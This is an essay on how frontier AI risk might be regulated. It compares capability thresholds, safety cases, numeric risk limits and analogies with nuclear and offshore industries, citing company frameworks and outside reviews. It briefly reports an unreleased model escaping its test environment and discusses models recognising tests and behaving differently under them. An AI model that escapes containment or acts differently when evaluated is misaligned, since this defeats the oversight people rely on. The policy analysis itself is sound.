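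A list also lets a company decide in advance how it will respond to a hazard. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of such a model, even if the company had no plans to release it, so OpenAI did not first have to decide whether cyberattacks were serious enough to warrant them. The threshold does not fully explain the company's pause in training, which Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also links to the escape of an unreleased model from its test environment.

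OpenAI's framework combines a list with a duty. The threshold determines when OpenAI must act, and the safeguards must then meet an open-ended standard by leaving the risks "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI has also called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns, however, that lists of capabilities leave out harms that build up slowly, such as large-scale discrimination.

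Naming a capability does not guarantee that anyone can measure it. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

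Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The threshold was evidently open to interpretation, but it gave METR a specific claim to dispute. Under a duty to keep risk acceptable, METR and Anthropic could have agreed that risk was low and not pursued the question of automated research any further.

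### Safety cases for AI

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers argue for the safety of each model, starting from the assumption that it is unsafe. A company's framework sets a policy for all its models. A safety case applies to one model and must also explain why staying below the framework's thresholds is safe enough. Developers can use four kinds of argument:

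- *Inability*: the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried.
- *Control*: safeguards would stop it.
- *Trustworthiness*: it could cause harm but reliably does not.
- *Deference*: other AI systems have verified that it will not.

According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases work better than specific rules when rules are hard to write and slow to change, developers know much more than officials, and the risk is high. It also helps if there are only a few developers and they have the resources to do the work. Buhl and colleagues think frontier AI largely fits this description, though experts disagree about how high the risk is. They acknowledge that outsiders may find safety cases harder to scrutinise than rules, and that enforcement depends more on the regulator's judgement. Regulators could use the cases to identify good practice and write it into rules for later models of similar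 ability.

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, the argument that a model can't cause serious harm. They expected that argument to fail once models became dangerous enough. Researchers had much weaker methods for supporting the other three arguments.

In October 2025, Anthropic published an early attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is an inability argument. Others concern the models' alignment and the safeguards around them. The seventh is that the company's analysis of possible threats is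 sufficient. An unforeseen hazard would make that claim false, and no test can rule one out.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. More capable models will undermine this argument from limited capabilities. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

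OpenAI has also moved towards safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making them harder to build rigorously than in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

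An AI company still decides whether its own safety case is good enough, whereas Britain's offshore regulator can reject an operator's case. Outside reviewers only partly make up for this. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its critical reviews show that it will disagree with Anthropic in public, but Gyges's point about authority stands. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, although it made no redactions, and has since agreed to terms that remove the veto and give METR more access.

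### Can regulators put a number on acceptable risk?

A regulator could instead set a limit on the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's annual risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

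Risk limits let a company compare very different dangers in the same units and spend its safety budget where it would do the most good. The company commits to them before it sees its risk estimate, so it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company also remains free to find better safeguards.

A risk limit can also help to set a capability threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that five criminal groups a year try to shut down a power grid and each has a 0.1% chance of success. Society will accept at most 0.001 extra successful attacks a year because of a new AI model. The model may then raise each group's chance by no more than 0.02 percentage points:

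0.001 ÷ 5 = 0.0002

The answer depends heavily on how many groups will try, which the developer probably doesn't know.

| Groups trying each year | Permitted rise in each group's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 percentage points |
| 5 | 0.02 percentage points |
| 50 | 0.002 percentage points |

Even if the middle row were right, testers would need hundreds of thousands of trials to reliably detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.12%. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold, and they recommend generous safety margins.

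A limit on total risk should in principle also cover unforeseen hazards, but risk estimates leave them out, as estimates for reactors do. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate separate stages of an attack. For now, they recommend using risk estimates to inform capability thresholds and other major decisions, but not to determine them.

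### Where the comparisons with older industries break down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often note that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that there is no agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when a policy does not transfer, because the reasons it fails are informative. Five differences are relevant to the choice between lists and duties.

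AI capabilities can change within months, so a hazard list would need constant revision, which favours a general duty. But the evidence in a safety case goes out of date quickly too. METR's November review covered models from 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. A company would have to keep its safety case up to date after release.

The range of uses also favours a general safety duty, because a list of dangerous capabilities will omit many of the things people do with a general-purpose model. But the duty is hard to meet, because a developer can't analyse every use the way an oil company analyses one platform. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to make safety cases for specific applications instead of for general release.

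The shortage of accidents to learn from is a problem for both hazard lists and general duties. People drafting a list have few past cases to guide them, and companies have few failure rates to put in a safety case. A regulator enforcing a duty limited to recognised hazards may struggle to show that the industry recognised a particular one. Reports of near misses would help with all three problems.

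Developers know far more about their models than regulators do. This favours a general safety duty if the developer must prove its model safe, as under Britain's offshore rules. If the regulator must prove the danger, as OSHA does, the company benefits from withholding what it knows, and a hazard list with set tests would probably work better.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar in emissions tests, but engineers had programmed them to, whereas an AI developer may not know that its model is doing it. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A misleading result could place a dangerous model below a capability threshold or support a false claim in a safety case, so this problem favours neither design.

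Developers therefore also need safeguards that work even if the tests were wrong. OpenAI has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Like the smoke-tight refuge on an oil platform, it could limit the harm from a cause nobody predicted, but only if someone notices the problem and gives the order in time.
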